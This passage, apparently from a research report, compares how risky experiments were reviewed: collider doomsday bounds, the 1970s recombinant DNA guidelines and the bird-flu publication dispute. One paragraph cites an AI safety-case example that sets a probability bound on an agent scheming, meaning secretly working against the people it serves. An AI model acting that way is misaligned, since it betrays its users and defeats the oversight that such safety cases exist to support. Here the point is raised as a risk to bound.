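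10⁻⁶ per year × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

The main limit from the stars is two million times higher than this. Johnson notes that American regulators are also strict. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a private company exposes one person to a one-in-a-million chance of death, yet the Department of Energy started RHIC based on a report that described a one-in-10,000 risk to the whole planet as comfortable.

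So far the calculation covers only people alive today. To include future generations, Kent assumed a population of 10¹⁰ over the billion years the Earth has left, with each life lasting a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times as many as a disaster would end immediately, and lowers the acceptable risk to 10⁻²² per year. All the lunar limits are far above this level, but the panel's figure for vacuum decay, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, is well below it.

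Kent admitted that this estimate was crude and that it is hard to say who bears the loss if future people never exist. The British board required that future people get at least as much protection as people now, but its rule was meant for people who will live near buried waste and doesn't settle how bad it would be if nobody were born. Kent suggested asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, since those who answer no can ignore the 10⁻²² figure.

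### Replies to Kent

The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not an estimate, as Kent stressed. If current theory is correct, the risk is zero. But he argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. A bound can still be useful as part of a larger case, but he warned that the RHIC bounds were not independent of the theoretical case, because the bounds also relied on theoretical assumptions.

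Kent's critics also objected that he counted harms and ignored benefits. This objection is weak against the 120-death test, because people who reject an experiment that would certainly kill 120 have already taken its benefits into account. It is stronger against the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, because basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and Kent accepted that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he pointed out that a benefit can justify a risk but not make it negligible, and that RHIC's defenders had called the risk negligible.

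Another reply is to compare the experiment's risk with natural risks. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years and might well wipe out humanity, which puts the natural risk of extinction at roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it adds less than about 10⁻⁹ per year to that risk. The main star limit narrowly fails this test and the best lunar limit passes. Kent knew thoughtful people who found the test reasonable, but he did not see why one danger should excuse another that is easy to avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly justify this by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Besides, people may be able to deflect asteroids.

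Some objected that limits as strict as Kent's would stop all progress. He replied that physicists could probably have lowered the RHIC limits considerably with more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments, and that some experiments might have to wait.

The 120-death test is Kent's best argument, since it requires only a judgement about deaths that everyone understands. The 10⁻¹⁵ limit is easier to dispute, because it allows only about one expected death every 200,000 years and comes from a rule for waste sites, where extra caution mostly costs money. Still, it shows how far the collider physicists' idea of a comfortable margin fell short of what regulators demanded elsewhere.

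### When the argument itself may be wrong

Kent deliberately did not address whether the theoretical case for safety was good enough without the bounds, a question on which the panel's final position depended. In his companion paper, he had pointed out that physicists cannot establish a limit of, say, 10⁻⁸ unless they are at least that confident in every assumption behind it. A one-in-a-million chance of error is nothing to worry about in ordinary research, but he called it "alarmingly high" when a global catastrophe is at stake.

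Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. All three worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens, *A* that the safety argument is sound, and ¬*A* that it is not. A safety report gives only *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The public wants to know *P*(*X*), the probability all things considered:

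*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|¬*A*) *P*(¬*A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and readers give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed they consider disaster unlikely, and put that at one in a thousand too. Then:

*P*(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. For a disaster that kills six billion people, the expected deaths rise from 6 to about 6,000. Making the original calculation ten times more precise would barely change the total risk, but halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

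The same applies when theory puts the risk at exactly zero, because that makes *P*(*X*|*A*) zero but leaves the second term. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Mangano, who helped write CERN's 2008 safety report, once spoke of probabilities that low for a black hole disaster at the LHC.

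Some tiny probabilities are trustworthy. Lottery operators can rely on odds below one in a million because they know exactly how the draw works and have watched many draws. The formula also makes little difference to larger risks, since adding one in a million to a reported 10 percent chance of disaster doesn't matter.

### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

To estimate *P*(¬*A*), Ord and colleagues divided an argument into theory, model and calculation. In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model is the choice of which bodies to include and where they are. The calculation works out the path. If *T*, *M* and *C* mean that each part is good enough for the purpose, then:

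*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) *P*(*M*|*T*) *P*(*C*)

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in practice. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate the planet's age at 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low, because nobody knew then that radioactivity supplies more heat. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the nuclear theory but left a reaction out of their model. Calculations can also fail through simple mistakes, such as the mixed-up units that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter.

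For actual rates, Ord and colleagues had to collect figures from wherever they could find them:

- Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations.
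- About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.
- Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88 percent.

None of this measures how often theoretical physicists get a safety argument wrong. They have more time than a nurse on a ward, and many of the errors in these samples were too small to affect a conclusion. But many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. One in a thousand is therefore a guess at the chance that a long argument is wrong, but a figure of one in a billion would need unusual evidence to justify it.

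The collider papers themselves contained errors. The published version of Kent's paper doubled the panel's weakest limit. The mistake did not affect his argument, but it stood for years until Johnson queried the figure and Kent corrected it in 2015. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar's argument, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the argument is flawed.

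In 2005, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a more serious flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if vacuum decay were common and had destroyed most planets, anyone still alive would see a long, safe history. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than the RHIC panel had assumed, and no one noticed this until the collider had been running for five years. The problem is less serious for exploding stars, because people could live to see one. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year.

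That is still reassuring, and the flaw did not change the conclusion. But the panel's limit for vacuum decay had been 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, more than a hundred trillion times lower, and that extra precision was lost as soon as someone found the flaw.

### Why a second argument helps

No safety argument can rule out that it is itself flawed, but a second argument may still hold if the first fails. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example, this would reduce the second term from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

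Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's paper on black holes at the LHC for this approach. Its argument from dense stars matters only if black holes do not evaporate and also lose their electric charge.

Real arguments are rarely independent enough to allow simple multiplication. The same two physicists worked out every part of this one, so a blind spot of theirs could affect more than one part. The dense-star argument at least uses different evidence from the theory of evaporation. For RHIC the overlap was greater, because the best lunar limit relied on the theory of strangelets. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that researchers estimate the same risk with separate theories and models.

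### Can anyone know *P*(*X*|¬*A*)?

The formula needs the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what it is. A critic could say that this makes the formula useless. But when an estimate is very small, an unknown error is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be higher by far more.

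To address the first complaint, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, which is already generous. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, *P*(*X*|¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's is seriously flawed, then *P*(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word.

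This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but 0.15 percent is less demanding than they suggest. A mistake in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking disaster unlikely, but it does not make disaster likely. A strangelet disaster would still need all four of the RHIC panel's conditions to hold, and an error in the count of cosmic rays makes none of them more likely. If each condition had an independent one-in-ten chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be one in 10,000, or 0.01 percent, well under the 0.15 percent limit. These numbers are only illustrative, and one deep error about the physics of quarks could affect several conditions together. Still, the example shows that people can use evidence to argue about *P*(*X*|¬*A*), and CERN could have published such an argument.

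The lack of a plausible mechanism is also why the formula does not forbid everyday actions such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists had described specific ways it could cause a disaster. Even so, anyone can invent a scenario, and a scenario deserves a significant probability only if some evidence supports it.

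Ord and colleagues also applied the test to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection, that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. It notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to work with rough expert judgement. The paper adds that worries about absurdly small probabilities don't apply to AI, because the claimed risks are "very far from tiny".

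*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates the two quantities in the formula by distinguishing the probability of safety stated in a claim from the confidence that the supporting argument deserves. The claim that a model poses no cyber risk is the strongest possible, but it may deserve little confidence. A weaker claim, such as that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most 1 percent, may be easier to support.

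*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example in which an AI agent writes code for a company called RobotCorp. The safety case has to show that the chance of unacceptable harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000. Half of this allowance goes to mistakes and half to scheming, in which the agent secretly works against the people it serves. This meets Kent's demand for a stated limit, but the argument must also be reliable enough to support that limit. Suppose reviewers saw a 1 percent chance that the scheming argument was unsound. Even if a sound argument reduced the risk to zero, they would have to show that the chance of harm given an unsound one was below 1 in 400.

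## How was recombinant DNA research reviewed?

Unlike the collider physicists, the biologists who reviewed recombinant DNA research in the 1970s had no calculated upper limit on the risk to argue about. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium with a few foreign genes would survive outside the laboratory, or make anyone ill if it did. So the biologists first stopped the experiments that worried them most, then let most of the work restart behind containment barriers. Over the following years, the US government loosened the rules as evidence came in.

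### The 1974 pause

The technique uses enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and leave "sticky" ends, so pieces from different organisms will join if the same enzyme cut them. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described using one such enzyme to join two plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA, that carried resistance to two different antibiotics. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The next morning those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

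The academy gave the job to Paul Berg, whose own plan to put tumour-virus DNA into *E. coli* had alarmed colleagues two years earlier. Berg picked the other members of his committee. The eleven people who signed its letter included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, so some of the researchers most involved in the new work were asking to halt part of it.

In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous, so a new piece of DNA might spread widely. The group acknowledged that they were judging "potential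 rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazard and write guidelines.

The letter had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

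### Who went to Asilomar, and what they left out

The letter had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chaired it and drew up the final invitation list. About 90 of the guests were American and 60 came from twelve other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists or worked in neighbouring fields, and a few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists came (AI Impacts counts twelve) and agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Daniel Singer, the husband of one of the organizers, chose a small panel of lawyers.

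No organization had a formal seat at the conference. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted the absence of ecologists "with a global point of view". On the third morning, copies of an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, circulated in the hall. It argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

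David Baltimore opened the meeting by setting aside two subjects, altering human genes and making biological weapons. He told the audience to concentrate on how hazardous the experiments were and how to carry them out safely. This made the meeting manageable but excluded the uses of the technique that most troubled many outsiders.

Three working groups had to propose rules for different kinds of DNA. After the plasmid group produced a long and cautious report, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, immediately asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such restrictions, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

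The virus group at first considered existing safety rules for tumour viruses sufficient for most experiments. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign the group's statement and submitted a one-page minority report. He wanted researchers to wait for specially weakened carriers before they put animal-virus DNA into bacteria. A day later the group issued an amended statement that endorsed both physical barriers and weakened organisms, and all eight members signed it.

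The lawyers spoke on the last evening. They predicted that government would insist on having a say and described a possible lawsuit over an infected worker. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks", to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organizers stayed up all night writing a statement, and Berg called for a show of hands on it on the final morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

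### Matching containment to the estimated hazard

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment means laboratory equipment and procedures that keep organisms in. Biological containment, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner had pressed for at the meeting, means using bacteria and carriers of DNA that can hardly survive or spread outside the laboratory.

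| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Laboratory | Host and carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA of bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
| Low | Joining DNA of bacteria that do not normally swap genes, with no sign of added danger | Restricted access, no sucking liquids up by mouth, cabinets for work that makes spray | Ordinary until safer ones exist |
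| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, and air pressure that keeps air flowing inward | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could make an organism severely dangerous | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested to grow only in the laboratory |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or more than 10 litres of culture making a harmful product | None considered adequate | None considered adequate |

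The statement treated DNA from mammals, especially primates, as riskier than DNA from frogs or flies, based on a guess from general biology that it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The scheme ranked experiments without assigning a probability to any of them. Berg and colleagues called the rankings interim and said others would have to revise them up or down.

The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Turning it into detailed guidelines took another sixteen months. The committee drafted the text, and Fredrickson, then NIH's director, invited scientists and members of the public to a meeting about it in February 1976. He sent some of their questions back to the committee and issued the guidelines that June.

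The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) compares P1 to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. A P3 laboratory draws air inward like a giant fume hood. In P4, scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

A second scale, EK1 to EK3, covered biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with certain approved carriers. At the higher levels, researchers had to use versions of K-12 that were weakened further, for instance by a need for nutrients that are scarce in nature or by sensitivity to sunlight and bile. They also had to send NIH data on how well these bacteria survived, and the committee had to approve the bacteria. The guidelines specified a combination of levels from the two scales for each kind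 of experiment, so a weaker organism could sometimes make up for a less secure room.

These precise details all concerned the barriers, because the hazard was still poorly understood. A speaker in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quoted the guidelines' own admission that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on" but not known without data, which were mostly unavailable.

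### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In June 1976 the city council held public hearings, at which Mayor Alfred Vellucci speculated that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. According to a 2026 retrospective in Cambridge Day, questioners asked scientists whether the danger was zero, and answers about probability were poorly received. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 work and for a board to study the hazards. The council later extended the halt.

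The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected it to spend its time fighting over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. So he appointed residents who had no stake in the research.

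Nine people served, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a social worker, Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban policy. None did biological research, but two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. The other doctor was the city's health commissioner, who started as chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Hayes took over as chair.

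Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval, and could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its members heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) lists witnesses ranging from NIH officials and eminent supporters of the research to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, whose magazine published the article. Cambridge Day compares the board to a jury listening to both sides.

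Researchers at Harvard and MIT supported the work with a public relations campaign that The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* calls the first of its kind. Cambridge Day concludes that supporters made the more polished case, but also that the existing data favoured them.

In January 1977 the board reported that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions:

- Every P3 experiment had to use an organism weakened to at least the EK2 level.
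- Laboratories had to monitor whether organisms were escaping, and to support studies of local health.
- The universities' own safety committees had to become stronger and include someone to represent laboratory technicians.
- A new city committee would oversee all such research in Cambridge.

Work that needed more containment than P3 and EK2 could not take place in the city. The board also wanted the federal government to extend its rules to industry and keep a register of laboratory workers, so that doctors could detect illnesses that took years to appear.

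Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the EK2 rule made P3 laboratories safe enough for P4 experiments and knew of no other NIH-funded site with such a rule. Hayes answered that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the precaution was only a small burden on researchers. The board had borrowed the idea from a University of Michigan study. The study recommended EK2 hosts at every level, but the university's regents limited the requirement to P3 and P4 to save money. The laypeople found their most important safeguard in other groups' reports and saw a reason to adopt it.

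Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said it had educated itself very successfully. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's attempt to ban the research completely, then passed the board's proposals unanimously. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that after voting for the law, Vellucci filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed it.

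The board did not simply accept the experts' assurances. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many safety claims rested on analogy and on sweeping extrapolation from little data. In its report, the board argued that the value of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

The ordinance was the first local law in the United States on genetic experiments, and eight other cities and two states later passed their own. The city committee still exists, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee, believes that clear rules helped attract the companies.

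### Could anyone test the hazard?

To test whether bacteria could spread a tumour virus, researchers had to put the virus's genes into bacteria, which was one of the experiments that people feared.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, solved this by choosing polyoma virus, which infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents but does not harm people. A tiny dose can infect a mouse, which then makes antibodies that are easy to detect, so even a rare transfer of live virus from the bacteria ought to show up. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues joined the virus's complete DNA to a plasmid and put the plasmid into weakened K-12 in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They fed the living bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and looked for antibodies.

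They published the results in *Science* in 1979. The bacteria carrying the plasmid infected none of the mice. The viral DNA was still infectious, since mice became infected when the team cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. In a companion experiment, the team used a phage, a virus that attacks bacteria, to carry the polyoma DNA. Phages carrying two copies joined end to end infected some mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

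So bacteria were a very poor way of spreading this virus, but the risk was not exactly zero. The experiment tested only one virus and did not test toxin genes. Still, it directly tested a feared mechanism, which the collider physicists could not do because they had no way to make a harmless strangelet and observe it.

At Asilomar, Anderson and another British bacteriologist had already presented experiments in which K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Biologists also had growing evidence that bacteria exchange DNA in nature much as they do in recombinant DNA experiments, an argument similar to the one collider physicists make about cosmic rays.

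Scientists even had some data on people exposed to SV40, the monkey virus that Berg wanted to put into *E. coli*. In the late 1950s, manufacturers had unknowingly contaminated polio vaccine with the virus, and several million people had received the vaccine. The data that scientists reviewed in 1973 showed no change in cancer rates, though they agreed that they needed a fuller study.

### How the rules loosened

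In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest classes entirely. In January 1980 it also relaxed the physical requirements for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Many researchers using K-12 could then notify a committee at their own institution instead of sending NIH the details. After 1978 NIH revised the rules about every three months.

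The 1974 letter asked NIH for a programme of experiments to evaluate the hazard. NIH made its first big relaxation of the rules in the 1978 revision, nine months before it settled a formal plan for that programme in September 1979. The polyoma results were also published after the revision, so NIH relied heavily on the expert consensus at Falmouth when it relaxed the rules. The later experiments supported that decision.

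The review process also became more open as NIH relaxed its rules. NIH had to publish each proposed change for comment at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in an open meeting. The 1978 proposals drew 170 responses.

The committee began with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976, at the committee's suggestion, NIH added two laypeople, a professor of government and a bioethicist. The 1978 revision enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Each institution's safety committee had to include at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community.

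Congress never made the NIH guidelines legally binding on all researchers. Members introduced sixteen bills in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. NIH could withhold money from institutions that broke the guidelines, while companies without federal funding complied voluntarily.

As the original fears faded, the committee turned to putting genes into people, one of the subjects that Baltimore had set aside at Asilomar. By 1990 it was considering a plan to insert marker genes into cancer patients, and the NIH (2002) guidelines required it to review gene-transfer trials before any patient enrolled. In 2019 NIH renamed the committee, ended its review of individual trials, and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies. By then, other federal bodies had taken up the review of dangerous pathogen experiments.

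### Responsible self-regulation, or a way to keep control?

In the favourable view of this history, researchers noticed a possible danger in their own work, stopped before anyone was hurt, and accepted rules that slowed their work and cost them money. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes ill-founded, though it did not consider the techniques entirely free of risk.

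Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar by its outcome, which nobody there could have known. The warning is fair, and it applies to critics who call the rules excessive as well as to admirers. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2015 that his committee had privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. In 2007 he had said that they overestimated the risks but were sensible to be prudent without data.

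Critics object less to the rules than to who decided what they covered. Park and Thacher complain that the NIH panel consisted mostly of scientists who were using the technique or planned to, and that some of its advisers had commercial interests in the technique. They quote one member, Sidney Udenfriend, who feared "brush fires" if communities helped decide about biohazards. The historian Susan Wright goes further in *Molecular Politics*, which treats risk assessment as a political process and covers the Falmouth meeting in a chapter called "Defusing the Controversy."

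Some of the best evidence for this charge comes from Fredrickson, who was sympathetic to the scientists. By his account, fear of outside regulation helped produce the agreement at Asilomar, and Joshua Lederberg, a prominent geneticist there, worried openly that its proposals might become legislation. Berg had started the controversy, then chaired both the committee that called for the pause and the conference that ended it. This was a poor arrangement by the standards of independence, even if he behaved honourably throughout.

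The Cambridge board's review is the strongest reason to doubt that the scientists twisted the evidence to keep their work going. The board's members had no careers in molecular biology to protect and heard the opponents at length, yet they reached nearly the same verdict on safety as the scientists. But they were answering the same narrow question about public health. Park and Thacher regret that the board never asked who would profit from genetic engineering or what the alternatives were, though no lay panel could have done so under Sullivan's terms. The review therefore supports the scientists' judgment on containment but does not resolve the complaint about their choice of question.

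### The fiftieth anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people, including biologists, ethicists, policy specialists and artists, met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The programme covered biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms into the environment, which the 1975 meeting had left out or barely touched. Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast made for the anniversary, presents the original story as a dilemma over whether scientists are responsible for what others do with their work, which is largely the question Baltimore had put aside.

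The 2025 meeting also discussed mirror life. Many biological molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Proteins in every known organism consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade much of the immune system of people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognize molecules by their shape. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

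Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the 38 scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, and they now recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. As in 1974, researchers were calling for a halt in their own field, but this time long before anyone could do the experiment. Biological containment also looks less promising than it did for K-12. A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium depend on special nutrients, but the scientists doubted that such safeguards would be reliable enough, since someone else could remove them or build a version without them.

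Researchers can test part of the danger without building a mirror organism, for example by checking how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules. The dispute over how early to stop is harder to resolve. Few people want to ban mirror-image proteins, which might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But a working mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make those drugs much easier to produce and also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

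## How have experiments on dangerous pathogens been reviewed?

The biologists at Asilomar worried about making a dangerous organism by accident. By 2011, some virologists were deliberately giving a dangerous virus new abilities to learn whether it could acquire them in nature. The US government has since rewritten its rules for such work several times. Most of the changes affected who identifies risky projects and who advises on them, while the agency funding the research has usually kept the final decision.

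### Two papers on bird flu

In October 2011 two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed nearly 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. To learn whether H5N1 could ever cause a human pandemic, both teams had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded both studies.

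The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, described the board as an independent expert committee that advises NIH, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, NIH's parent department), and other agencies. The board can only make recommendations. Both teams had already done the experiments, so it could judge only how much of them to publish.

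In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out key details. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), an article by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported another fear, that publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely. Even if every reader meant well, the papers were therefore an information hazard, a risk created by publishing true information that others could use to cause harm.

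A group of experts convened by the World Health Organization then favoured full publication. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had sponsored both studies, attributed the different outcome to new data that the WHO group had seen first and called on the NSABB to reconsider, according to the medical news site MDedge. The two teams revised their papers and added data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that on 30 March 2012 the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

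In a letter that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused federal officials of planning the second meeting to make the board reverse itself, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). (Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP's news.) The board had originally wanted journals to publish only brief announcements, with the full methods going to vetted experts. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials effectively removed this option, so members had to choose between full publication and none. Osterholm thought this only postponed the problem, because he had heard at the meeting about another result from Fouchier that could raise the same issues.

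CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports NIH's denial. New data are a good reason to change a verdict, and the vote alone can't show whether the agenda was slanted. But NIH had paid for the research, arranged the meeting at which the board judged it, and employed the man who had asked for a second vote. Because the compromise was no longer an option, members who wanted some restriction had to vote to suppress the whole paper, and six did.

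The affair drew attention to how late the review came. In 2012 the government also issued a policy that required federal funders to check their own life-science projects for results that someone could misuse. In 2014 a second policy gave part of this job to the institutions doing the research.

### The 2014 pause

On 17 October 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Researchers could still test natural strains, unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. About 18 NIH projects may have met the definition. The government also encouraged scientists who already had public or private funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

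Biologists had asked each other to stop in 1974, but this time the White House took the decision away from the funding agencies, at least temporarily, and enforced the pause by withholding funding. The pause was meant to give the NSABB and the National Academy of Sciences time to work out how the government should judge an experiment's risks and benefits before approving it.

### Two estimates, forty million times apart

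Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a centre for health security. They wanted a quantitative risk assessment, directed by people with no clear personal stake in the outcome, and they gave an example of how to do one:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads widely × deaths in the resulting pandemic

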